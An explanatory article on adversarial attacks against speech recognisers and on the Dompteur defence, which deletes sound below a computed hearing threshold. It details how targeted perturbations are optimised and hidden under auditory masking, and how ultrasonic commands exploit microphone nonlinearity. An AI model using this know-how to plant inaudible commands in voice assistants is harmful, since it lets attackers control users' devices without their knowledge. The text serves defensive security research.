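# Removing inaudible sound from training audio to protect speech recognition against adversarial attacks

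## Speech recognition, adversarial examples and the limits of hearing

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. Voice assistants, video captioning and dictation software use it, and the best systems make few mistakes. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly compares 86 systems on 12 collections of recordings. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) puts the error rate of the leading systems on that leaderboard at around 4.4%, with about 2% on text read aloud and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech.

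Speech recognisers process parts of a recording that listeners don't hear, and an attacker can use those parts to make a recogniser transcribe a command that nobody heard. One proposed defence removes the inaudible sound from both the recordings used to train the recogniser and those it later transcribes. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a recogniser called *DOMPTEUR* that works this way.

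### From recording to text

A speech recogniser receives a recording as a list of numbers, each a sample of the sound wave at one instant. At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, a five-second recording contains 80,000 numbers and can carry frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues put the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, so much of the frequency range in a recording is of little use for speech.

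Software first applies a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each frame. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, in which a frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so the five-second recording produces about 500 frames. The result is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell is a time-frequency component, meaning one frequency at one moment, and the defence works by deleting such components.

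The recogniser then turns the grid into features, the numbers that the neural network receives. It usually drops the phase and takes the logarithm of the strength. Many systems also pool neighbouring frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which follows perceived pitch. The mel scale and the logarithm both roughly imitate human hearing, but neither determines whether a sound is audible. The logarithm even brings faint components closer to loud ones, so energies of 1,000 and 1,000,000 become 3 and 6.

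The next step depends on the recogniser's design. Kaldi, the open-source toolkit on which Eisenhofer and colleagues built Dompteur, is a hybrid recogniser, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The network, called the acoustic model, takes the features and outputs a probability for every phone (a distinct speech sound) in every frame. The hidden Markov model represents speech as a path through a series of states, roughly the successive sounds of words, with a probability for each step from one state to the next. The network's output gives the probability of each state at each moment, a pronunciation dictionary links phones to words, and a language model gives the probability of word sequences. Decoding combines these to find the most probable path, usually with the Viterbi algorithm, and the words along that path are the transcription. Developers train the acoustic,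 pronunciation and language models separately, which *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes as a possible drawback.

An end-to-end recogniser replaces the chain with one network, trained on recordings paired with transcripts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) already described this as the prominent approach, and it uses the word "knife" to show how the two designs differ. A hybrid system's dictionary lists three phones for the word, each matching a stretch of audio. An end-to-end network typically outputs letters or groups of letters, and no stretch of audio corresponds to the silent k, so the network has to learn the spelling from examples.

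DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recogniser which Mozilla released in an open version, assigns a probability to every letter, the space and a "blank" in each audio frame. Decoding merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks, so h, e, l, l, blank, l, o becomes "hello". Whisper has a separate decoder that produces the text piece by piece, based on the audio and the text so far.

### Adversarial examples

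An adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered on purpose so that the recogniser transcribes it wrongly. Let x be the original recording, or carrier, and δ the perturbation, the sound that the attacker adds. The altered recording is then

$$x' = x + \delta,$$

added sample by sample. The carrier is often speech, though music and birdsong also serve.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcription, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular text. In an example from Eisenhofer and colleagues, a targeted attack makes the system transcribe a recording of "Play the Beatles" as "Unlock the front door". In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because a misspelt word does little for the attacker. The research on inaudible commands is about targeted attacks.

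Carlini and Wagner tried such an attack on 100 recordings. They chose ten wrong transcriptions for each at random and got DeepSpeech to output every one exactly. The perturbations averaged −31 decibels (dB) relative to the original recordings. Decibels express a ratio on a logarithmic scale, on which each 10 dB is a tenfold difference in energy. This figure compares peaks, so the largest sample of the perturbation was typically about one thirty-fifth the size of the largest sample of the original recording. That is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

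The method works because a neural network is a differentiable function. An attacker can therefore compute, for each of the 80,000 samples in a five-second recording, whether raising or lowering it would make the target text more probable. The attacker adjusts all the samples slightly, computes again, and repeats this up to several thousand times while keeping δ small.

An attacker needs the network's parameters to compute these gradients directly. A white-box attacker has the parameters and knows everything else about the system. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and observe the outputs. Keeping the system secret is still weak protection, because a black-box attacker can use those outputs to build an approximate copy of the recogniser, run a white-box attack on the copy, and use the resulting audio against the original.

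The most important attacker to test a defence against is an adaptive one, who knows about the defence and accounts for it when computing the perturbation. A defence can stop every existing attack merely because those attacks were not designed to get around it. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that, by 2021, other researchers had broken every defence proposed for speech recognisers up to then. In their own tests, Eisenhofer and colleagues assume an adaptive white-box attacker with complete control over the input and no limit on how loud δ may be.

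### What listeners cannot hear

The absolute hearing threshold is the level below which people cannot hear a tone at a given frequency, even in silence. The usual reference point, 0 dB, is about the faintest 1,000 Hz tone that a young person with undamaged hearing can detect. The ear is most sensitive between 2,000 and 5,000 Hz, where the threshold falls to about −9 dB, and it needs much more energy at the low and high ends of its range. When a stereo is turned down, for example, the deep bass disappears before the voices do. Very short sounds are also harder to hear. A 20-millisecond tone has to be about 10 dB stronger than a 200-millisecond one to be heard.

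Other sounds raise the threshold of hearing, an effect known as auditory masking. Suppose someone in a quiet room can just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 dB. With a vacuum cleaner running, the scratching may have to reach 26 dB, a rise of 16 dB in the threshold. The threshold also varies between listeners, so another person might need 30 dB.

When the two sounds occur together, the effect is called frequency masking because it depends on how close they are in frequency. A strong tone at 1,000 Hz easily masks a weaker one at 1,100 Hz but has much less effect on one much further away in frequency. Loud low sounds mask higher ones better than the reverse.

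In temporal masking, a loud sound hides a faint one that comes shortly before or after it. Somebody who slams a door may miss a faint click that follows immediately, because the ear needs a moment to recover. As a rule of thumb, the effect covers sounds up to about 20 milliseconds before the loud sound starts and about 100 milliseconds after it stops. Bidelman, Jennings and Strickland (2015), in *PsyAcoustX*, attribute the masking of later sounds to processes in the inner ear. They tentatively attribute the weaker, shorter masking of earlier sounds to attention or to listeners confusing the two sounds.

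How long masking lasts depends heavily on the duration of the masking sound. Necciari, Laback and colleagues (2016), in *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli*, played four listeners 10-millisecond bursts at 4,000 Hz. For nearby frequencies, masking fell by 20 to 40 dB when the second burst started 5 milliseconds after the first, and was generally under 10 dB at delays beyond 10 milliseconds. Earlier experiments with masking tones of 100 to 500 milliseconds had found masking at delays of 100 milliseconds and more.

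Audio compression has long relied on masking. An mp3 encoder estimates which parts of the music will be masked and stores them less precisely. These estimates are rough. Necciari and colleagues note that audio software that models masking in both time and frequency usually just superimposes one curve on the other, and that measurements on listeners clearly contradict the result. Any hearing threshold a program computes, including the one used in the defence, is therefore an approximation for a typical listener.

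### Measuring errors and loudness

The standard measure of a transcription is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with a reference text and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words in the reference,

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Harrington and colleagues illustrate word error rate (WER) with the sentence "I was at home". If the output is "He was at home", one word in four is wrong and the WER is 25%. The WER is also 25% for "I was not at home", because the measure does not account for meaning.

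The choice of reference depends on the question. For accuracy, the reference is what the speaker really said, and a low WER is good for the user. For an attack, Eisenhofer and colleagues use the attacker's target text, and only a WER of 0% counts as success. The true text would be the wrong yardstick there, as a small invented case shows. The speaker says "play the Beatles" and the attacker wants "unlock the front door":

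| Output of the recogniser | WER against the true text | WER against the target text |
|---|---|---|
| play the Beatles | 0% | 75% |
| lay a beagle | 100% | 100% |
| unlock the front door | 100% | 0% |

Garbled output and hijacked output get the same score when measured against the true text, although only the hijacked output opens the door. The score can also exceed 100%. If the target has four words and the recogniser outputs twelve different ones, that counts as four substitutions and eight insertions, which gives a score of 300%. This tends to happen when an attack fails and the recogniser transcribes the original sentence.

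WER leaves out how loud the attack was. For that, Eisenhofer and colleagues use the segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNRseg), which compares the energy of the carrier with the energy of the perturbation in short segments and averages the results in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNRseg} = \frac{1}{K} \left( 10 \log_{10} \frac{E_1(x)}{E_1(\delta)} + \dots + 10 \log_{10} \frac{E_K(x)}{E_K(\delta)} \right)$$

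K is the number of segments. E₁(x) is the energy of the carrier in the first segment, calculated as the sum of its squared samples, and E₁(δ) is the energy of the perturbation in the same segment. The notation continues in the same way up to segment K. Eisenhofer and colleagues use segments of 256 samples, or 16 milliseconds. A lower value means a louder attack, and a negative value means that, on this average, the perturbation has more energy than the carrier.

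Suppose a recording has just two segments, a loud vowel and a quiet pause. The carrier has 1,000 units of energy in the vowel and 10 in the pause, and the perturbation has 10 in each. The ratios are 100 and 1, or 20 dB and 0 dB, which average to an SNRseg of 10 dB. Pooling the energy across both segments would give a ratio of 1,010 to 20, about 17 dB. This would make the attack seem quieter than it is, because the vowel's energy would dominate the result and obscure the noise in the pause. However, SNRseg does not model hearing. Two perturbations of equal energy get equal scores even when the carrier completely masks one and leaves the other clearly audible, so SNRseg is only a proxy for what a person would notice.

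### The idea under test

Eisenhofer and colleagues aim to make attacks audible to people, which they think would make the attacks much less dangerous. They do not try to rule attacks out, because an attacker who controls the input can always replace the carrier audio with the spoken command, and a recogniser that rejected this would also have to reject commands from its owner.

Attackers have learned to keep a perturbation below the hearing threshold, where the recogniser still responds to it. A filter that removes everything below that threshold before the audio reaches the neural network removes such a perturbation too, so anything the attacker still gets through has to be loud enough to hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare this to reducing the attack surface of a computer system by closing entrances that no legitimate user needs.

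Almost by definition, nobody can attack a recogniser through sound that never reaches it. But experiments must test whether people really do not hear the sound that the filter removes, and whether the recogniser can transcribe ordinary speech without it.

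## How attacks hide a command below the hearing threshold

Carlini and Wagner limited the size of the largest sample in the perturbation, which tends to spread a faint noise evenly over the recording. Listeners can hear this noise in pauses, although loud vowels mask it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played such recordings to listeners, and 66% heard noise in them, compared with 19% for unaltered recordings. Psychoacoustic hiding instead puts the perturbation where the carrier masks it, so it can be fairly strong in some places as long as it stays below the hearing threshold there.

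### Hiding a command from Kaldi

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique with a white-box attack on Kaldi. The researchers fed the altered files directly into the recogniser, so no loudspeaker, room or compression changed the sound.

The attacker must first choose a target output for Kaldi's neural network, which produces probabilities of speech sounds rather than text. Many outputs lead to the same words. For example, a slow "unlock the front door" passes through the same sounds as a fast one but stays longer on each. The simplest choice is to divide the carrier recording equally among the sounds of the target text. Schönherr and colleagues instead used forced alignment, which developers normally use in training to match a transcript to a recording. It finds the timing at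 which the target text best fits the carrier, so the attacker can change the audio less.

Gradient descent then moves the audio towards that goal through many small adjustments. The steps that turn sound into features are all differentiable, so Schönherr and colleagues attached them to the network and computed gradients back to the individual audio samples.

The hearing threshold restricts these adjustments. The software computes it once, from the carrier, with the model of hearing used in mp3 compression. For frame t and frequency k, the room left for the perturbation is

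$$\text{room}(t,k) = H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda$$

The room left to change a component of the sound is H − D + λ, where H is the hearing threshold, D is the level of the change made so far, and λ is a tolerance that the attacker chooses, all in decibels. If the threshold for a component is 40 dB and the tolerance is 20 dB, a change of 30 dB leaves 30 dB of room, and a change of 60 dB leaves none. The software shrinks each component's gradient as its room runs out and sets it to zero when none is left. A further factor gives more weight to components with a high threshold.

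Schönherr and colleagues tried this on 70 recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Without the hearing threshold or forced alignment, the WER against the target text was 1.43%, so nearly every attack worked, but the noise was clearly audible. Adding the threshold with a tolerance of 20 dB raised the WER to 64.29%. Forced alignment brought it back down to 36.43% and also reduced the noise. The choice of tolerance matters a great deal, as their results for speech after 500 rounds show:

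| Tolerance λ | WER against the target text | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold used | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Even at zero tolerance, some of the perturbation exceeds the threshold, partly because changing one component also changes its neighbours, so the command is not always completely hidden. Music hid the commands better than speech did, and at zero tolerance the perturbation in music exceeded the threshold by an average of 2.02 dB.

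The attack succeeds much more often if the attacker can keep running it until it works. In another test, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings with target texts at random, excluding pairs in which the target was too long for the recording. They did this 100 times for each setting and allowed up to 5,000 rounds. The attack failed only twice in the best setting, speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, which gave their headline success rate of 98%. It failed nine times in the worst setting, music with zero tolerance. Computing 500 rounds for a ten-second file took less than two minutes on a desktop processor.

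A looser tolerance can give a quieter perturbation than a strict one, because a strict attack needs more rounds and each round can add noise. Among successful attacks, the ratio of carrier to perturbation energy was 15.88 dB without the hearing threshold, 21.76 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB and 19.38 dB with a tolerance of zero. This ratio covers the whole recording, unlike SNRseg.

### What people heard

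Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to type out what they heard over headphones in a soundproofed room. Each person got nine original recordings, nine successful attacks and three perturbations without the carrier, and could replay them as often as they liked. The listeners' WER against the true text was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacks. They made errors mainly because none of them was a native speaker and the sentences were difficult financial news, not because of the perturbation. Their WER against the hidden text was far above 100%, and the only matching words were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the original sentence. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbations played alone.

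People who missed the command may still have heard the noise. In a separate test, listeners rated versions of the same recording from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. Schönherr and colleagues kept the ratings of 27 people and dropped three who had failed the built-in checks. Attacks that used the hearing threshold scored significantly better than attacks that did not, but the original usually scored higher than both. The attacks that used the threshold often scored above 80 for only one of the nine recordings, which was of twittering birds. This test is harder than what an attacker would face in practice, because a victim would have no original for comparison.

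### Penalising audible sound

Qin and colleagues came closer to inaudibility. Their target was Lingvo, an end-to-end recogniser from Google, for which an attacker can aim at the text directly and needs no separate alignment. They did not scale the gradients. They added a term to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{net}} + \alpha \cdot \ell_{\theta}, \qquad \ell_{\theta} = \text{average over } k \text{ of } \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

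The term ℓ_net is small when the recogniser outputs the target text. In the masking term ℓ_θ, p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and θ_x(k) is the masking threshold of the carrier. A component 5 dB above the threshold adds 5 to the sum. Components below the threshold add nothing, so making them quieter does not reduce ℓ_θ. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

Minimising both at once from the start proved difficult, so Qin and colleagues first looked for a quiet perturbation that produced the target text, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. They then removed the limit on its size and pushed it below the masking threshold, raising α while the attack worked and lowering it when the attack failed.

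All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo output the target transcription, a different full sentence each time. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

A listening test covered 100 of these attacks, with participants recruited online and wearing headphones. When people heard one recording at a time and were asked to report any background noise, 23% heard noise in the attacks and 19% in the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Differences were again easier to hear in direct comparison. Given an original and an attack, people picked the original as the more natural recording 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They judged such a pair identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same recording.

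Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) later reported results less favourable to the attacker in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, which used a more detailed masking model against a different end-to-end recogniser. Their 25 listeners rated 82% of the originals as clean but only 36% of the masked attacks. The researchers explicitly asked about artifacts and manipulations, which may have made listeners more suspicious, and each listener judged only two recordings of each kind. Still, the results suggest that people may hear a perturbation even after an algorithm has pushed it towards a computed hearing threshold.

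The same study also shows that a perturbation's energy is a poor predictor of its audibility. The masked perturbations were much stronger, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 7.06 dB, against 22.74 dB for attacks that only minimised the perturbation's energy. Yet listeners rated only 14% of the weaker, unmasked attacks as clean.

### What hiding costs the attacker

Hiding a command below the hearing threshold greatly limits how the attacker can change the audio, as the rising error rates in the attack on Kaldi show. The hidden perturbations are also fragile. Schönherr and colleagues found that converting their attacks to mp3 garbled the target text, although it did not restore the original. They suspected that training a recogniser on mp3 audio would only move its weakness into the audible range. They saw this as a limitation of the countermeasure in 2018, but Dompteur, which Schönherr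 co-wrote three years later, aims to produce that same shift.

*WaveGuard* (2021) uses this fragility to detect attacks. It transcribes each recording before and after a mild distortion and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ greatly. With each of five distortions, including coarser rounding of the samples and a lower sampling rate, it identified Qin and colleagues' masked attacks with 99 to 100% accuracy. After distortion, the transcripts of these attacks were also closer to the original text than those of any other attack in the comparison. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. An adaptive attacker can prepare for a distortion, but evading the detector required clearly audible noise when it rebuilt the audio from a compressed mel-scale representation.

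Making an attack more robust generally makes it louder. Carlini and Wagner made their attacks survive mp3 compression by accepting about 15 dB more distortion, an increase that would make it hard to keep a command below the hearing threshold.

Playing an attack through a loudspeaker disrupts it more than compression does. The loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the microphone also picks up echoes from the walls. None of Qin and colleagues' masked attacks worked in simulated rooms. When the researchers optimised the perturbation over many simulated rooms and kept the masking term, the success rate rose to about 50%, but 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for the originals in the same test.

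In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) measured how much hiding a command weakens an attack played in a real room, again using Kaldi. They computed 20 attacks for each setting and counted those that produced the exact target text. When the simulation covered a short stretch of echo, five attacks worked without hearing thresholds and none worked with them, while SNRseg improved from 7.6 to 11.5 dB. With a much longer stretch, two attacks worked in each condition, but the thresholds roughly doubled the average WER against the target, from 33.3% to 69.6%.

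### Masked attacks over the air in 2026

Researchers still use psychoacoustic hiding on digital files. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies it to software that cleans up noisy speech, with tolerances from 0 to 40 dB. Progress has been slower on attacks played over the air.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) describes an attack on wav2vec 2.0, an open-source end-to-end recogniser, through a portable loudspeaker and a laptop microphone. The attack combines a masking penalty like Qin and colleagues' with simulations of more than 700 rooms, the equipment's limited frequency range, and random time shifts. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises whenever the attack works in every simulated room. Protopopov planned to raise it to 1, but gave up because each increase took far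 more computation than the last.

At the highest penalty weight tested, 0.15, wav2vec 2.0 output the exact target text in four of ten playbacks of the same recording, compared with none at a weight of zero. The WER against the target fell from 44% to 9%. Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack but found that it helped. However, generating the attack took 11.5 hours with the penalty and one hour without it, so some of the gain may come from the extra optimisation. A masked attack can now work through a loudspeaker some of the time, but people still heard the perturbation in this one as noise.

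Attacks that don't use masking can cause far more errors over the air, at least when the attacker doesn't need a particular transcript. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that reshapes the speech itself. When the altered speech was played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones, the WER against the true text was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way.

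### Ultrasonic commands

Some inaudible attacks use ultrasound instead of masking. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) transmitted spoken commands at frequencies above the 20,000 Hz limit of human hearing. They tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. Their successful attacks included making an iPhone start a FaceTime call. The maximum range of the attack varied by device, from a few centimetres to 175 centimetres.

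This attack exploits the microphone hardware. The attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with the waveform of the command, v(t). An ideal microphone would pass on only ultrasound, which the next stage of the device filters out. Real microphones and amplifiers also produce a small component proportional to the square of the incoming signal. As *SUAD* (2025) sets out, once the device has filtered out the high frequencies, what remains is

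$$\frac{B}{2}\left(v^2(t) + 2v(t) + 1\right),$$

where B is the strength of the squared component. The middle term is the command itself, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The constant carries no sound, and the v² term is distortion that the recogniser can usually tolerate.

A psychoacoustic filter can't remove a command sent by ultrasound because it works on digital audio, which at 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. By then the ultrasound is gone, the command looks like normal speech, and nothing in the file indicates that the room was silent. The filter estimates what a person would hear if the recording were played back, and since a person would hear the command, the filter leaves it in.

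A defence has to act before the sound reaches the microphone. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a small 3D-printed attachment that does this by absorbing sound between 16,000 and 40,000 Hz. In controlled tests at the distances where the attacks normally work, it stopped every case of the three ultrasonic attacks tested.

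## How the filter finds and removes inaudible sound

Dompteur removes sound from a digital recording in two stages. A psychoacoustic filter deletes every component below a computed hearing threshold, and a band-pass filter then deletes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. Both stages treat every recording the same way, without checking whether someone has tampered with it.

### The steps in order

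The software that Eisenhofer and colleagues built first computes the short-time Fourier transform S(n,k), which gives the strength of frequency k in frame n. It then computes a hearing threshold H(n,k) for each of these components, using the psychoacoustic model from MPEG-1, the standard that introduced mp3. Comparing the two gives a mask M, a grid of zeros and ones:

$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

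The comparison uses the magnitude of S, on the same decibel scale as H. The margin Φ is a number of decibels that the developer chooses. Finally, the software multiplies each component by its mask value:

$$T(n,k) = S(n,k) \cdot M(n,k)$$

A component therefore either disappears or passes through unchanged.

The band-pass filter comes between feature extraction and the neural network, and sets everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz to zero. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose these limits by training models with many pairs of limits and keeping the pair that gave the most accurate model. This band is wider than the 300 to 5,000 Hz that they give for the human voice. Unlike the mask, the band-pass filter isn't based on what people can hear. It removes a hum at 150 Hz or a hiss at 7,500 Hz, although people can easily hear both.

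The band limits are the same for every recording, but the software must compute new hearing thresholds for each one because masking depends on what else is audible. For an attacked recording, it computes the thresholds from the carrier and the perturbation together, since it never receives the original. A loud perturbation can therefore mask quieter parts of the carrier, which the filter may then delete.

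Eisenhofer and colleagues also published the psychoacoustic filter as a separate program that reads a folder of audio files and writes filtered copies, which a developer could use with any recogniser, not just Kaldi.

### Computing the threshold

Qin and colleagues published a compact set of threshold formulas for their attack on Lingvo. The formulas simplify the MPEG-1 model in places but follow the same steps, so they show how this kind of filter determines what is audible.

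A digital recording doesn't specify how loudly it will be played. The software therefore shifts all levels so that the strongest component is at 96 dB and treats the results as real sound levels.

The absolute threshold, for hearing in silence, depends only on the frequency f in hertz:

$$\mathrm{ATH}(f) = 3.64\left(\tfrac{f}{1000}\right)^{-0.8} - 6.5\, e^{-0.6\left(\frac{f}{1000} - 3.3\right)^2} + 10^{-3}\left(\tfrac{f}{1000}\right)^4$$

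The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, the second lowers it around 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive, and the third raises it again at very high frequencies. The formula gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. It is a fitted curve, so it can differ from measured thresholds by a few decibels.

Masking needs a different frequency scale. Each frequency makes a particular place in the inner ear vibrate most strongly, and sounds mask each other most when those places are close together. The Bark scale measures distance in these terms:

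$$b(f) = 13 \arctan\left(\tfrac{0.76 f}{1000}\right) + 3.5 \arctan\left(\left(\tfrac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right)$$

One Bark corresponds to one critical band, a range of frequencies that the ear processes more or less together. The band is about 100 Hz wide at low frequencies and more than 1,000 Hz wide around 6,500 Hz.

Next, the software looks for maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. In Qin and colleagues' version, a masker must be stronger than its immediate neighbours, above the absolute threshold, and the strongest component within half a Bark. The software adds the energy of the two neighbouring components to the masker's own to get its level, L.

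Each masker then raises the threshold around it. For a masker at b_m Bark and another component at b Bark, let Δ = b − b_m be the distance between them. The masker alone would put the threshold for that component at

$$T = L - 6.025 - 0.275\, b_m + \mathrm{SF}$$

$$\mathrm{SF} = \begin{cases} 27\,\Delta & \text{if } \Delta \le 0 \\ \left(-27 + 0.37 \max(L - 40,\, 0)\right)\Delta & \text{if } \Delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

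The fixed terms put the threshold several decibels below the masker's level, even at the masker's own frequency. The spreading function, SF, lowers the threshold further as the distance from that frequency grows. At lower frequencies, the threshold always falls by 27 dB per Bark. At higher frequencies, it falls more slowly when the masker is loud, which matches how loud low sounds mask higher ones.

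The last step combines all the maskers with the absolute threshold by adding energies:

$$H = 10 \log_{10}\left(10^{\mathrm{ATH}/10} + 10^{T_1/10} + 10^{T_2/10} + \dots\right)$$

If two maskers would each set the threshold at 40 dB on their own, together they set it at about 43 dB, because doubling the energy adds 3 dB.

*Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) describes a filter that uses nearly the same formulas but skips the search for maskers and treats every component as a masker. The paper prints the spreading function with its signs reversed, which would make masking grow with distance from the masker, and it omits the square from the Bark formula. The versions above are therefore better for rebuilding the filter.

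The full MPEG model also separates tones from noise. ISO/IEC's *Digital Audio* (1995), which adapts the model to lower sampling rates such as 16,000 samples per second, counts a peak as a tone if it exceeds certain nearby components by at least 7 dB. The model then adds up the remaining energy in each critical band and treats the sum as one noise masker. It sets a higher masking threshold for noise because noise hides other sounds better than tones do. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000) describes a pair of experiments in which a narrow band of noise at 80 dB hid a tone of up to 76 dB, while an 80 dB tone hid noise of only up to 56 dB.

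Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a tone to make sure the perturbation stayed hidden. For an attacker, setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high, but both errors matter for the filter. A threshold that is too low leaves inaudible sound in the recording, where an attacker can use it, and one that is too high deletes audible speech.

### One tone and its neighbours

Suppose that a frame contains a 1,000 Hz tone at 70 dB. The tone lies at about 8.5 Bark, so the threshold at its own frequency is

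$$70 - 6.025 - 0.275 \cdot 8.5 \approx 61.6 \text{ dB}.$$

One Bark higher, at about 1,170 Hz, the threshold has fallen by 27 − 0.37 · 30 = 15.9 dB, to 45.7 dB. One Bark lower, at about 850 Hz, it has fallen by the full 27 dB, to 34.6 dB. The absolute threshold is only about 3 dB in this region and makes practically no difference. The table shows what the filter does with the tone and with several weaker components, ignoring the small amount of masking that the weaker components add:

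| Component | Level | Threshold | Φ = 0 | Φ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,170 Hz | 40 dB | 45.7 dB | deleted | deleted |
| 1,170 Hz | 50 dB | 45.7 dB | kept | deleted |
| 850 Hz | 40 dB | 34.6 dB | kept | deleted |
| 1,000 Hz (the tone) | 70 dB | 61.6 dB | kept | deleted |

At Φ = 0, the filter deletes a 40 dB component above the tone but keeps an equally strong one below it, where the tone masks less. The slopes in the ISO/IEC standard differ somewhat and give masking thresholds of 44.6 dB above the tone and 27.6 dB below it, but they lead to the same decisions.

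The filter leaves some inaudible perturbations in place because the mask applies to the total sound in each cell. If an attacker adds a 50 dB sound at exactly 1,000 Hz, the tone's cell is still far above the threshold, so the filter keeps the whole cell, including the added sound. But this addition can change the cell's level by only about 0.9 dB. In a nearly silent cell at 1,170 Hz, adding a 40 dB sound might raise the level from 10 to 40 dB, which is a much larger change in the logarithmic features that the neural network receives. The filter deletes this second addition, and so removes the inaudible changes that would affect the features most.

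### What the margin does

At Φ = 0, the filter removes sound that is inaudible according to the model. Negative values leave some of this sound in the recording, while positive values also remove audible sound, such as the 50 dB component in the table, which is more than 4 dB above the threshold.

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked systems with the margin Φ set from 0 to 14 dB. At 12 dB, the filter keeps a component only if it has at least about 16 times the energy of a barely audible one, and at 14 dB about 25 times. A larger margin restricts the attacker more, but the recogniser also makes more mistakes on ordinary speech.

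The margin Φ is the defender's counterpart to the tolerance λ in the attack by Schönherr and colleagues. λ lets a perturbation rise somewhat above the hearing threshold, and a positive Φ can delete sound in that same range. A positive margin also covers some of the error in the thresholds, but it means the filter no longer removes only inaudible sound. At Φ = 12, the filter keeps only components that stand out clearly from their surroundings, and people can hear much of what it discards.

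The last row of the table shows that the formulas can't describe Dompteur exactly. At Φ = 12, the tone would have to be louder than 73.6 dB to be kept, so the filter would delete the loudest sound in the frame. It would also delete any other masker below 7,000 Hz, because the formulas never put the threshold more than about 11.7 dB below a masker in that range. Yet Dompteur still transcribes more than 90% of words correctly at Φ = 14, so its thresholds must be lower relative to the loud parts of speech. With the 24 dB gap that Painter and Spanias report for a tone masking noise, the threshold at 1,000 Hz would be 46 dB, and the filter would easily keep the tone at a margin of 12 dB. The example shows how the filter works, but a given Φ may remove much less in Dompteur than the table suggests.

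### Other ways to remove sound

Dompteur grew out of an experiment with mp3. Ruhr University Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) describes an early version in which Eisenhofer put an mp3 encoder in front of Kaldi. The encoder already forced the hidden commands into audible noise. An mp3 encoder rounds the signal more coarsely where masking is strong, keeping the rounding error below the hearing threshold, whereas Dompteur's mask deletes masked sound outright.

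Rounding affects a perturbation less predictably than a mask does. As a simplified example, suppose the encoder rounds values to the nearest ten, so it stores 43 as 40. If an attacker adds 1, the encoder still stores 40, which removes the perturbation. If the attacker adds 3, the encoder rounds 46 to 50, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 10. Only values below 5 become zero, as they would under a mask.

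How much an mp3 encoder discards also depends on the file size. The review *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* explains that an encoder short of space raises its thresholds and accepts audible errors, while one with plenty of space can store the sound more precisely than masking requires. Some later encoders guarantee a minimum precision in every relevant band, because rounding whole bands to zero leaves holes in the sound that people can hear as artifacts. Dompteur's mask creates such holes on purpose, which is acceptable because its output only has to be good enough for a recogniser, not pleasant to listen to.

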